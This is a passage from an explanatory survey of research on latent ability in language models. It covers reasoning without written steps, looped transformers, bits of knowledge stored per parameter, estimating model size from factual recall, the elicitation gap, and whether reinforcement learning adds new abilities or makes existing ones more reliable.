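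Another reader suggested that the extra tokens let the model try different approaches internally, much like taking the best of several attempts. A third pointed out that a transformer can only use earlier tokens, so it first processes the start of a problem without the question, but has the question available when the problem is repeated. This would explain why repetition helps, but filler would need a different explanation, perhaps that the model copies parts of the problem onto the filler tokens. Nobody in the discussion tested these ideas.

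Greenblatt took the results to mean that models have some ability to direct their internal processing, which he called "meta-cognition". When readers questioned the term, he agreed that he should have qualified it more. He also accepted that all the gains could come from better arithmetic, even on word problems, because a model that understands a problem can still get the final calculation wrong.

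### How much a model can do without writing

Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, extended this work to 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), and 43 sets of tasks. They prevented the models from reasoning in text before answering and measured each model's time horizon, which is how long a person typically needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. If a model succeeds on 80% of one-minute tasks, 50% of three-minute tasks and 20% of nine-minute tasks, its horizon is three minutes.

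GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, the longest of the models tested. The horizon had doubled about every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. OpenAI has since released newer models, so the current maximum is probably higher. If the trend continues, the horizon would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

The human times are the weakest part of this measurement. Some came from existing data or small trials, but Ward and colleagues relied on estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for many tasks. They therefore also measured a question's difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini used in any successful attempt at it. By this measure, GPT-5.5 could answer half of the questions for which o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens. This horizon doubled about every 437 days, so both measures show substantial growth.

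The model may recall a result that a person has to work out, so "three minutes" doesn't mean that it goes through the same steps a person would. Some of the tasks do test factual recall. But answering at once is unusual for models trained to reason in text, so better prompting might raise the scores.

For software tasks where models can write out their reasoning, an earlier study found that time horizons doubled every 182 days, about twice as fast. The two trends diverged after GPT-4. Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement since then has come from written reasoning rather than more reasoning within a single forward pass. Models have also gotten better at answering immediately, but added layers may not be the reason. Redwood Research found that open models haven't gotten much deeper in recent years. If the same is true of OpenAI's models, they are getting more done in about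 the same number of sequential steps.

### Using the same layers again

A looped model can take more steps without adding parameters or generating extra tokens. It runs a block of layers, feeds the block's output activations back in, and repeats this before predicting a token. Four passes through 12 layers give as many rounds of processing as 48 separate layers, with a quarter of the layer parameters. Opaque serial depth grows in proportion to the number of loops.

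Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, tested whether looping increases what a model knows or how well it uses what it knows. To measure knowledge, they trained small models to memorize invented biographies. Models with one loop and models with four loops stored about the same amount, roughly two bits per parameter.

The reasoning problems were nested arithmetic expressions in which each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. For example, 5 × 6 + 4 is 11, because 34 leaves a remainder of 11. The models had to answer without writing any intermediate results. The table gives their accuracy on expressions with 24 operations.

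| Distinct layers | Run once | Looped to make 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 11.0% | 92.2% |
| 6 | 20.0% | 35.1% |
| 12 | 34.8% | — |

Three layers looped four times did far better than 12 separate layers, with the same computation and a quarter of the layer parameters. All the models had a fixed training budget, so the 12-layer model might have caught up with more training. Looping seems to make procedures that repeat a step easier to learn, because the model can learn the step once and reuse it, whereas a conventional model has to learn it again in different layers.

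The same may be true of facts. To name the teacher of A's instructor, a model must first recall who the instructor is and then recall that person's teacher. A conventional model can't use the second fact if it is stored only in layers that the activations have already passed. A looped model goes through those layers again. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, looped models needed fewer training examples to learn questions that combined three facts. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) proves that a single looped layer can solve a general version of this kind of problem.

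Zhu and colleagues also trained full language models called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and four loops. The 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 82.4% on MATH500, a set of math problems, compared with 59.6% for the conventional Qwen3-4B. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, it scored 67.4%, compared with 73.2% for Qwen3-4B. This is consistent with looping helping reasoning more than memory, although the two models also had different training data.

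Researchers can change the number of loops in Ouro after training, so they can directly test the effect of more computation with the same weights. The table shows the 1.4-billion-parameter base model's scores on MMLU. It also shows scores on OlympiadBench, a test of olympiad-level science and math problems, for two versions trained to write out their reasoning.

| Loops | MMLU, 1.4 billion | OlympiadBench, 1.4 billion | OlympiadBench, 2.6 billion |
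|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 2.2% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 59.7% | 68.6% |
| 4 | 67.5% | 71.6% | 76.4% |
| 6 | 65.8% | 69.5% | 69.2% |
| 8 | 64.5% | 66.8% | 39.3% |

Comparing against the one-loop scores overstates the benefit of looping, because a model trained for a single pass would do better. Scores mostly fell when the model ran more than the four loops used in training. More computation with the same weights therefore helps only if the model has learned to use it.

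Ouro can also stop looping early when another pass is unlikely to help. It scored about 66% on MMLU with an average of 2.5 loops, close to its score with all four. Unlike the dense models described earlier, it can therefore use less computation on easy tokens than on hard ones.

Later studies have mostly found the same division between reasoning and knowledge. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) reports that looping improved models' predictions of math text but did little for commonsense questions that required more stored knowledge. These results are preliminary, and the study did not measure how many math problems the models solved. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026) combined looping with mixture-of-experts at a larger scale. With the same training compute, the looped model matched a conventional model about twice its size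 on reasoning tests.

Looping can also affect when a stored fact becomes available. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, trained small models on invented biographies and decoded their activations after each loop. In models with eight loops, most of the information readable at the end was already readable after about 3.8 loops if the model had memorized 20,000 people, but only after about 6.7 if it had memorized 100,000, though the final amount per fact was nearly the same. When the researchers trained the models to give the answer after every loop, almost all the information was readable after the first, which shows that the delay came from the training and that recalling a fact didn't require eight loops.

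For questions that combine several facts, Massoli and colleagues found that the intermediate answers appeared in the right order as the loops progressed. They then replaced the part of the activations that represented one intermediate answer with the corresponding part from a different question, and the later intermediate answers and the final answer changed to match. When the other question reached the same person or thing by a different route, the final answer stayed the same in more than 99.5% of cases. This is direct evidence that these models build each step on the result of the previous one. Csordás and colleagues had looked for this in large conventional models and had not found it.

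## Information stored and information retrieved: bits per parameter

A network's storage capacity is the most information, in bits, that training can put into its parameters. One bit answers one yes-or-no question, so ten bits can identify one possibility among 1,024. Running the same layers four times improved reasoning in Zhu and colleagues' models, but the models still stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter.

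Storage capacity grows roughly in proportion to the parameter count. "Capacity" has two other meanings, and the parameter count is a poor measure of either.

### Two other meanings of capacity

One meaning of capacity is the range of functions a network could fit. A straight line, ax + b, has two parameters but can't be positive, then negative, then positive at three points in a row. The curve sin(ax) has only one parameter, yet the right choice of a gives any pattern of positive and negative values at any number of suitably spaced points.

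The other is effective dimension, the number of directions in parameter space that the data pin down. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a and then by b. If the data show that the output is always six times the input, they fix the product ab but not a or b, since 2 × 3 and 1 × 6 work equally well. The model has two parameters and an effective dimension of 1. In larger models the data pin down some directions only loosely, so a common formula gives partial credit:

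effective dimension = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + c)

Here λᵢ measures how sharply the training error curves upward as the parameters move in direction i, and c sets how flat a direction must be to count as undetermined. If c = 1 and three directions have λ values of 99, 1 and 0, the effective dimension is about 1.5.

Double descent is a well-known case in which counting parameters misleads. As a network grows while its training data stay fixed, its error on new data first falls, then often rises near the size at which it can just fit every training example, and then falls again. Past that size, a larger network can represent even more functions that fit the training data and fail elsewhere, but it tends to make fewer errors on new data. The training data leave many directions in the larger parameter space undetermined, and training tends to settle on one of the simpler functions that fit.

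### Measuring storage with random text

It is hard to measure how much a model has stored from ordinary text, because a model can complete a passage it has never seen. For example, a model that can add can get a sum right without having stored it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoided this problem by training models on strings of random tokens, where no general pattern can help.

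They measured memorization as compression, meaning the number of bits that having the model saves when describing the data:

memorized bits = N × S × log₂V − Σ log₂(1/p)

N is the number of strings, S the number of tokens in each, V the vocabulary size, and p the probability that the trained model gives to each correct token. The vocabulary had 2,048 tokens, so each random token contains 11 bits and each 64-token string contains 704. If a model gives the correct token a probability of one half, describing that token takes one bit instead of 11, so the model has memorized 10 bits.

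Morris and colleagues trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random datasets of different sizes. The models memorized small datasets completely, but as the datasets grew, the amount memorized leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. These figures are lower bounds on what the parameters could hold, because training doesn't necessarily find the best way to use them.

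Doubling each parameter's precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average amount of retrievable data only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Most of the bits in a parameter therefore store no retrievable data.

Models trained on real text memorized individual passages until they reached capacity. With still more text, they memorized less about each passage. Their predictions of new text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity and improved once the dataset exceeded it, a pattern called double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can't store every example separately has to find what the examples have in common. When the dataset was large enough, models completed passages from it no more often than passages they had never seen, so completing a passage is weak evidence that a model has stored it.

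### Why estimates run from 0.8 to 3.6 bits

Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), trained models on invented facts of the form (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). They found that the models stored 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even with each parameter rounded to 8 bits. By their estimate, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Song and Ye, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), found a much lower figure of 0.785 bits per parameter when they trained tiny models to memorize random answers to random four-token inputs.

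| Study | What the models learned | What counted as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | Every token | 3.6 |
| *Physics of Language Models* | Invented facts | Facts the model could use in other tasks | 2 |
| Song and Ye | Random answers to random inputs | The answer only | 0.785 |

Some of the spread comes from what each study counted. Morris and colleagues counted any improvement in prediction. If training raises the probability of the right token from 1 in 2,048 to 1 in 512, that counts as two stored bits, though the model would almost never produce the token. Allen-Zhu and Li used a stricter standard, counting only knowledge that a model could extract flexibly.

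Song and Ye's models had to tell thousands of random inputs apart to give the right answers. Doing so presumably took up parameters, but only the answers, at just under seven bits each, counted toward the total. Training also worked against memorization by switching off a random 20% of the feed-forward activations at each step and continually pulling all the weights toward zero. The models were also small, with only two layers and about 5,500 to 20,700 parameters. Numerical precision can't explain the low figure, because these models used 32 bits per parameter. The study doesn't test how much each of the other differences contributes.

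The number of bits per parameter therefore depends on the kind of data, the training and the definition of storage. For facts that a model can use when asked, 2 bits is more relevant than 3.6.

### What one question draws on

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. At 2 bits per parameter, it can hold 2 gigabytes. The parameters themselves take up 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each.

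Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about one bit of storage for every 520 tokens. Such a model can't have kept most of its training text word for word.

A single fact needs very little of this space. In work on estimating model size from factual knowledge, Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, works out the cost of a founding year. If the year lies between 1500 and 2025, there are about 500 possibilities, which takes about 9 bits. A question about one founding year thus draws on about a third of a billionth of what the 8-billion-parameter model could store at the higher figure. (Linking the year to the right institution takes some more bits, but not enough to change the picture.)

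Almost everything a model has stored is therefore irrelevant to any one question. We can't infer from this whether the model has hidden abilities. When someone looks up one number in a phone book, the unused part of the book is just more phone numbers. The model also needs weights to parse the question, so answering it takes more than a third of a billionth of them.

### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

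If storage grows with size, a test of how much a model knows should give a rough idea of how many parameters it has. Li built such a test for models whose makers don't disclose their size. Its 1,400 questions ask for facts a model can't work out from other knowledge, such as when a minor museum opened or what a little-cited computer scientist works on. The questions are sorted into seven tiers of obscurity, defined by six "landmark" models of increasing size. A question goes into the third tier, for example, if the third landmark answers it correctly and the second doesn't.

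Li calibrated the test on 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, and the logarithm of size accounted for 91% of the variance in accuracy.

Some design choices make this fit look better than it otherwise would. Li discarded about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller landmark had answered correctly where a larger one had failed, which favors questions on which size helps. He also left out models that refused unusually often or that later training had damaged. A range of four orders of magnitude also makes a high R² easier to get.

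For mixture-of-experts models alone, R² was 0.67 with total parameters and 0.41 with active parameters. This agrees with Nakamura and colleagues' finding that adding idle experts improves memory more than reasoning, and it makes sense if facts are spread over all the experts, including those the model doesn't use for a given token.

Recall depends on model size, but it also rises with the number of documents that state the fact, which is different from how famous the fact's subject is. For the most prominent institutions and places in the test, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. Most texts that mention a famous bridge don't say when it opened.

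### How far to trust the size estimates

Li estimates a closed model's size by reading the calibration line backward, from accuracy to parameters. Because the line is shallow, small errors in accuracy become large errors in size. An error of 8 percentage points changes the estimate by a factor of about 3.2, which is also the width of Li's 90% prediction band in each direction. He estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a band from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. When he left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 86% of the predictions were within a factor of three of the true size. One of the worst predictions was 18 billion parameters for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

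Refusals can distort the estimates even more, because the test counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, only 51.1%. On the fifth tier, the older model refused 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%. Taken at face value, the drop in accuracy would mean Sonnet 4 was more than 20 times smaller. A change in refusal policy is a much more likely explanation, although the test can't show whether the newer model still has the facts it declines to give. Li therefore treats estimates for cautious models as lower bounds.

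The first version of the paper went further and put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Two LessWrong writers, Sturb and LawrenceC, reran its code for *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. That version subtracted points for wrong answers and stated that a model's score on a tier could go below zero, but the code rounded negative scores up to zero. This mostly helped small models, which guess more. They also flagged 131 questions, about 9%, as ambiguous or wrong, often because several researchers shared a name. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, but they don't trust that figure either. They see the change as evidence that the method is too sensitive to such choices.

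Li replied that he had produced the paper with AI agents in about four days and that the method "cannot reliably estimate" the sizes of closed models. The later version, which gives the 4.7 trillion figure, drops 89 faulty questions and no longer subtracts points for wrong answers. The same basic method has given estimates of 9.7, 1.5 and 4.7 trillion parameters for one model.

Sturb and LawrenceC also question how much the mixture-of-experts comparison shows. Most models in the sample have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range lowers R² by itself. The typical error in predicted size was only about 13% larger with active parameters than with total parameters. Total parameters still predict recall better, but by less than the R² values of 0.67 and 0.41 suggest.

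### The Densing Law: skills get cheaper, rare facts do not

If a fixed number of parameters holds a fixed amount of information, it is natural to ask how small models keep improving. Xiao and colleagues described the trend in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024). They define a model's capability density as

density = effective size / actual size

where effective size is the number of parameters that a reference model would need to get the same scores. A model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 8 billion has a density of 2. According to the law, the density of the best models doubles about every 3.5 months. At that rate, a model could match one released a year earlier with less than a tenth of the parameters. Tsinghua University, where the work originated, credits better architectures, training algorithms and data.

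The law has weaknesses as a measurement. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure a model's absolute ability, so density is relative and depends on the benchmarks used. Sturb and LawrenceC object that the reference models were tiny and that developers may have used more computation to train small models, which would explain some of the gain in ability per parameter.

Li tested whether the law applies to rare facts. Using 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, he estimated how accuracy on his questions changed over time among models of the same size. If density doubled every 3.5 months for these questions too, accuracy should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. It rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Sturb and LawrenceC had tried to overturn the same result in the first version by controlling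 for developer and model family and by changing the scoring, but the result remained each time.

Li also looked at scores that developers had published on standard tests:

| Test | What it covers | Models | Change per month at the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 30 | +1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic questions with more reasoning | 25 | +0.82 |
| MMLU | Academic questions | 30 | +0.58 |
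| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | +0.03 |

Scores at a fixed model size have risen faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. The SimpleQA figure is based on only ten models, but it agrees with Li's own test.

Information theory offers a plausible reason for the difference. A procedure for long multiplication works for every pair of numbers, so a better-trained model may find a shorter version of it or learn it more reliably. A museum's founding year is a single fact that no model can derive from anything else, however well it is trained. Li calls abilities like multiplication compressible and abilities like recalling the founding year incompressible.

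This limit applies only once a model's storage is full, and training can still change which facts the model stores. Li's result is an average over many models, with exceptions such as DeepSeek's V4-Flash, which beat the larger V3.2 on a factual test. Sturb and LawrenceC add that the Densing Law was never meant to cover factual recall, so Li's result narrows where the law applies but doesn't refute it.

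The comparison matters for claims about hidden ability because it separates factual knowledge from reasoning ability, both of which parameters can provide. A very large model probably knows more obscure facts than a small one of the same age, but a small new model may well reason better than a large old one.

### Facts that a model stores but does not produce

All these tests count a fact only if the model gives it when asked, and models often fail to give facts they have stored. Sometimes the grading is at fault. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, suspected that graders were rejecting correct answers over their wording. They restricted models to a single accepted form of each name, and the score of Llama 3.1 70B on general-knowledge questions rose from 32.3% to 46.0%. With the same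 restriction, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 33.0%, slightly above the larger model's unrestricted score. Some of the gain may instead come from the restriction ruling out wrong answers.

Other failures are real failures of recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the article's text up to the answer, typically about 100 words, and had it continue the text or answer a question. To see whether the model could recall the fact, they asked four questions without that context, two in the fact's original direction (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). A model passed the recall test only if most of its gradable answers to each of the four questions were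 right.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts by this test. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts without written reasoning, and 11–12% with it.

The size of this gap depends partly on the definitions, because a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but counts as recalled only if it succeeds on four questions. A hundred words of context might also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts. The 95–98% figure applies to facts in Wikipedia, many of them fairly prominent. On Li's most obscure tier, even the best models answered about 22–28% of the questions.

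The pattern of failures is stronger evidence that models can't always recall facts they have stored. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-read articles and 94.5% of those from the least-read, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it had stored, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. Models also recalled facts less well in reverse, but reverse questions were no harder when they were multiple-choice. The models had stored the link between the band and the club but had trouble recalling it when the question started from the less familiar of the two.

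A larger model doesn't necessarily recall a larger share of what it has stored. From the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to the 27-billion-parameter version, the share of facts the model had not stored fell from 85% to 23%, while the share it had stored but couldn't recall grew to as much as 40%.

#### Why the way of asking matters

Unlike a database, which gives the same date whether someone asks for it in a sentence or a table, a language model may not keep a single copy of each fact. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, found that when a model learned a fact for one task during training, it often couldn't yet use the fact in another. They then looked for the parameters behind each task and found different sets for the same fact. Any count of the parameters that hold a fact therefore depends on how someone asks for the fact.

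It may also help explain why written reasoning improves recall even for questions that need no intermediate steps. In Elhelo and colleagues' experiments, reasoning also brought in parameters tied to other tasks. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two more mechanisms. Extra tokens give the model more computation whatever they contain, much like the filler tokens in Greenblatt's experiments. Writing down related facts also makes the right one easier to retrieve, though if those facts are false, the final answer is more likely to be false too.

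Calderon and colleagues found that written reasoning helped models trained to reason recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts they hadn't stored. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from better access to existing knowledge. Li found a much smaller effect, an average gain of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning. Some of those models refused more often when they reasoned, which lowered their scores, whereas Calderon and colleagues didn't grade unanswered questions.

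*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, four reasoning models did not use reasoning to recall facts as well as they could on trivia questions, and that further training can improve their recall.

#### Answers that a thousand attempts do not produce

Some stored information doesn't come out even with many attempts. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured knowledge by how well a model ranks possible answers. For each question, they paired every correct answer with every wrong one and calculated

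K = pairs with the correct answer ranked higher / all pairs

They ranked the answers in two ways. One used the model's output, such as the probability of each answer, or of the word "True" when the model had to judge an answer. The other used a probe, a simple classifier that they trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activations.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Pairing each of the two correct candidate answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The output probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three of them, and the probe did so in all eight.

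Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best output-based method's. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

This is good evidence that the activations contain information that the output doesn't show. It is weaker evidence that the model could readily produce the answer, because recognizing a correct answer is easier than producing one, and the probe was trained on labeled examples to recognize correct answers from the model's activations. When the researchers used the probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they added the correct answer to the candidates wherever the model had failed to produce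 it, but doing that requires already knowing the answer.

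## Performance shown and performance obtainable: measuring the elicitation gap

Whether a model can answer questions like Gekhman and colleagues' depends on what help is allowed. The same weights get one score for a single attempt, another for the best of 1,000 attempts, and another when a probe selects the answer.

A usable definition of ability therefore has to include the method. Here, a model's ability at a task means the best score that someone can obtain from a given set of weights, using stated methods and a stated budget. The elicitation gap compares this with the score that the model shows in ordinary use or in an evaluation:

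elicitation gap = best score obtained − score shown

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.2% on Greenblatt's competition problems when it answered immediately and 90.6% when it reasoned in writing with a budget of 12,000 tokens, a gap of 45.4 points. A better prompt or a larger budget might have widened the gap, and nobody can try every method, so a measured gap is a minimum.

The definition contains no parameter count. A new prompting technique can widen a model's gap overnight without changing a single weight.

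The definition of obtainable performance needs a budget. With enough attempts, even picking tokens at random would produce a correct solution, so without a limit every model would count as having every ability.

### Many attempts at the same problem

The simplest way to get more out of a model is to ask it again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

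pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. This helps only if someone can recognize the right answer. A programmer can run tests on each attempt, but someone asking for medical advice usually has no such check. Taking the most common answer won't help either if a particular wrong answer comes up more than 2% of the time.

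Pass@k also counts lucky guesses. On a multiple-choice test with four options, pure guessing scores 25% with one attempt and 94% with ten.

The average over a set of problems can hide large differences between models. Here are two invented ones:

| Model | Chance of solving a problem | Score with 1 attempt | Score with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% on every problem | 10% | Almost 100% |
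| B | 100% on six problems in ten, 0% on the rest | 60% | 60% |

Model B is far more useful to someone who asks once. With 100 attempts and a way to check them, model A is better.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Much of the recent argument about reasoning models is over whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards turns something like model A into something like model B. This method has a model write several solutions to a problem, checks the final answers with a program, and makes successful solutions more likely.

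In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities, the trained model should solve more problems than its base model (the model before this training) even when both get many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts.

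Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 grade-school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of the problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning, so the correct answers don't seem to be lucky guesses. They concluded that the training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, did extend that range.

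Later experiments partly support this. *What Broke & Why* reports that reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by 2.1 points when it had one attempt, but lowered it from 66.7% to 63.3% when it had 64 attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterward. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the model could solve all 29 before training. Much longer training did bring a modest gain in reasoning, along with a larger gain from putting answers in the expected format.

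In other cases both scores rise. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through training. Its score rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256. They still think the training only made existing ability more reliable. That is reasonable for most of the problems, since the model could already solve 94.5% of them before the training, but it doesn't explain the rise to 96.9%.

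#### How solid the crossovers are

The point where the base model overtakes the trained one is hard to establish. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, reexamined nine public models, looking for strong statistical evidence that the trained model was ahead at some number of attempts and behind at a larger one. Only one model met this standard, narrowly, and none did after a correction for testing nine at once.

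Token limits were part of the problem. Base models tend to ramble, so a tight limit cuts off more of their solutions, which are then scored as wrong. When one pair of models was tested on the same 1,000 problems at different limits, there was no crossover at 8,000 tokens, an unconvincing one at 16,000, and a well-supported one at 32,000.

With the generous limit and 1,060 new competition problems, Yang confirmed crossovers for two 1.5-billion-parameter models at between about 10 and 60 attempts, but found no supported loss for two 7-billion-parameter models.

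The averages also hid differences between individual problems. One base model solved each of two competition problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On average the training helped with hard problems, and the loss at large k came from the 2–3% of problems on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. Even giving it a long stretch of a correct solution to continue from usually didn't help.

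Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, also found gains and losses that partly cancel out. During ordinary training, a 7-billion-parameter model began solving some problems it had previously failed in all 256 attempts, but stopped solving a larger number. A model can therefore learn to solve new problems even while its pass@256 falls.

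Chen and colleagues explain the losses with the pass@k formula. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256 but still makes the model's solutions less varied. When they trained only on problems that the model had just failed all eight times, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

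That result is harder to interpret than it looks. When all eight attempts fail, there is no correct solution to reward, so the training can only make the sampled wrong solutions less likely. The gains must come from approaches that the model could already generate, if only very rarely. The model may also still be able to solve a problem it failed in 256 attempts, since a model with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt will fail all 256 about 60% of the time.

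Many common training methods get no signal from problems that a model fails on all eight attempts, because they score each attempt against the group's average, and all eight score the same. To get around this, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained models in three rounds. In each round, they showed the model a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of the first model's ability, then applied reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

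#### A middle position

A model can also solve more problems just by becoming more reliable at each step. Suppose a solution takes 40 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It completes all 40 about once in 7,500 attempts, so 256 attempts give it a 3% chance. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model completes the solution 13% of the time and will almost certainly succeed within 256 attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning produces abilities that look new in this way, by making the model reliable enough at familiar steps to complete solutions that were out of practical reach.

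This account fits the mixed results better than either extreme. In the experiments so far, reinforcement learning has mostly made existing ability more reliable, though it has also enabled models to solve some new problems and left them unable to solve some they could solve before. The models tested had at most 32 billion parameters and most of the tests were math, so the balance may well differ for the leading commercial models.

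### How small a change can be

If training mainly makes existing ability reliable, a small change to the weights might be enough. Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, is a common way to make one. It leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

The smallest such addition has the same form as one of Bushnaq and colleagues' rank-one pieces. For an MLP matrix in their small model, it would have 3,840 trainable numbers, compared with the matrix's 2.4 million weights.

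*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) used small additions to a model, amounting to less than 0.5% of its parameters, to copy the effect of reinforcement learning. The additions were trained on just 100 problems to imitate a reinforcement-trained version of the model. In all four pairs of models, the model with the additions matched the reinforcement-trained version's accuracy on two math tests.

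#### The small subnetworks of 2025

Ordinary reinforcement learning can change every weight in a model. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after such training and found that only about 5–30% of the weights had changed. These weights were spread over nearly every matrix. When they repeated the training and let only those weights change, they got a nearly identical model. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples, changed most of the weights.

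Later measurements suggest that reinforcement learning appears to change only a small part of a network because of rounding, not because it finds the part where reasoning happens. Models usually store weights in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight can disappear. For example, a weight of 1.000 that should become 1.001 stays at 1.000.

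In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that a single training step changed fewer than 1% of the 16-bit weights but more than 99% of the 32-bit copies that the training software keeps. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) cites a finding that training entirely in 32 bits removes the effect.

The changes from reinforcement learning are still unusually small. Using a measure designed for the 16-bit format, *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that reinforcement learning left 36–92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6–18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. The 2025 finding is therefore good evidence that small changes are enough, but it gives little reason to think they are concentrated in a special part of the network.

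#### Thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, took this about as far as it can go. Their method replaces LoRA's trainable matrices with fixed ones and trains only a few coefficients:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the strongest directions of the original matrix, and each P is a small, fixed random matrix. Only the v's are trainable, and many weight matrices share the same ones. Training 13 parameters can therefore change far more than 13 weights, throughout the model.

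Training these 13 numbers with reinforcement learning raised the score of a Qwen2.5 model with 7.6 billion parameters from 76% to 91% on the grade-school math test GSM8K. The numbers take up 26 bytes.

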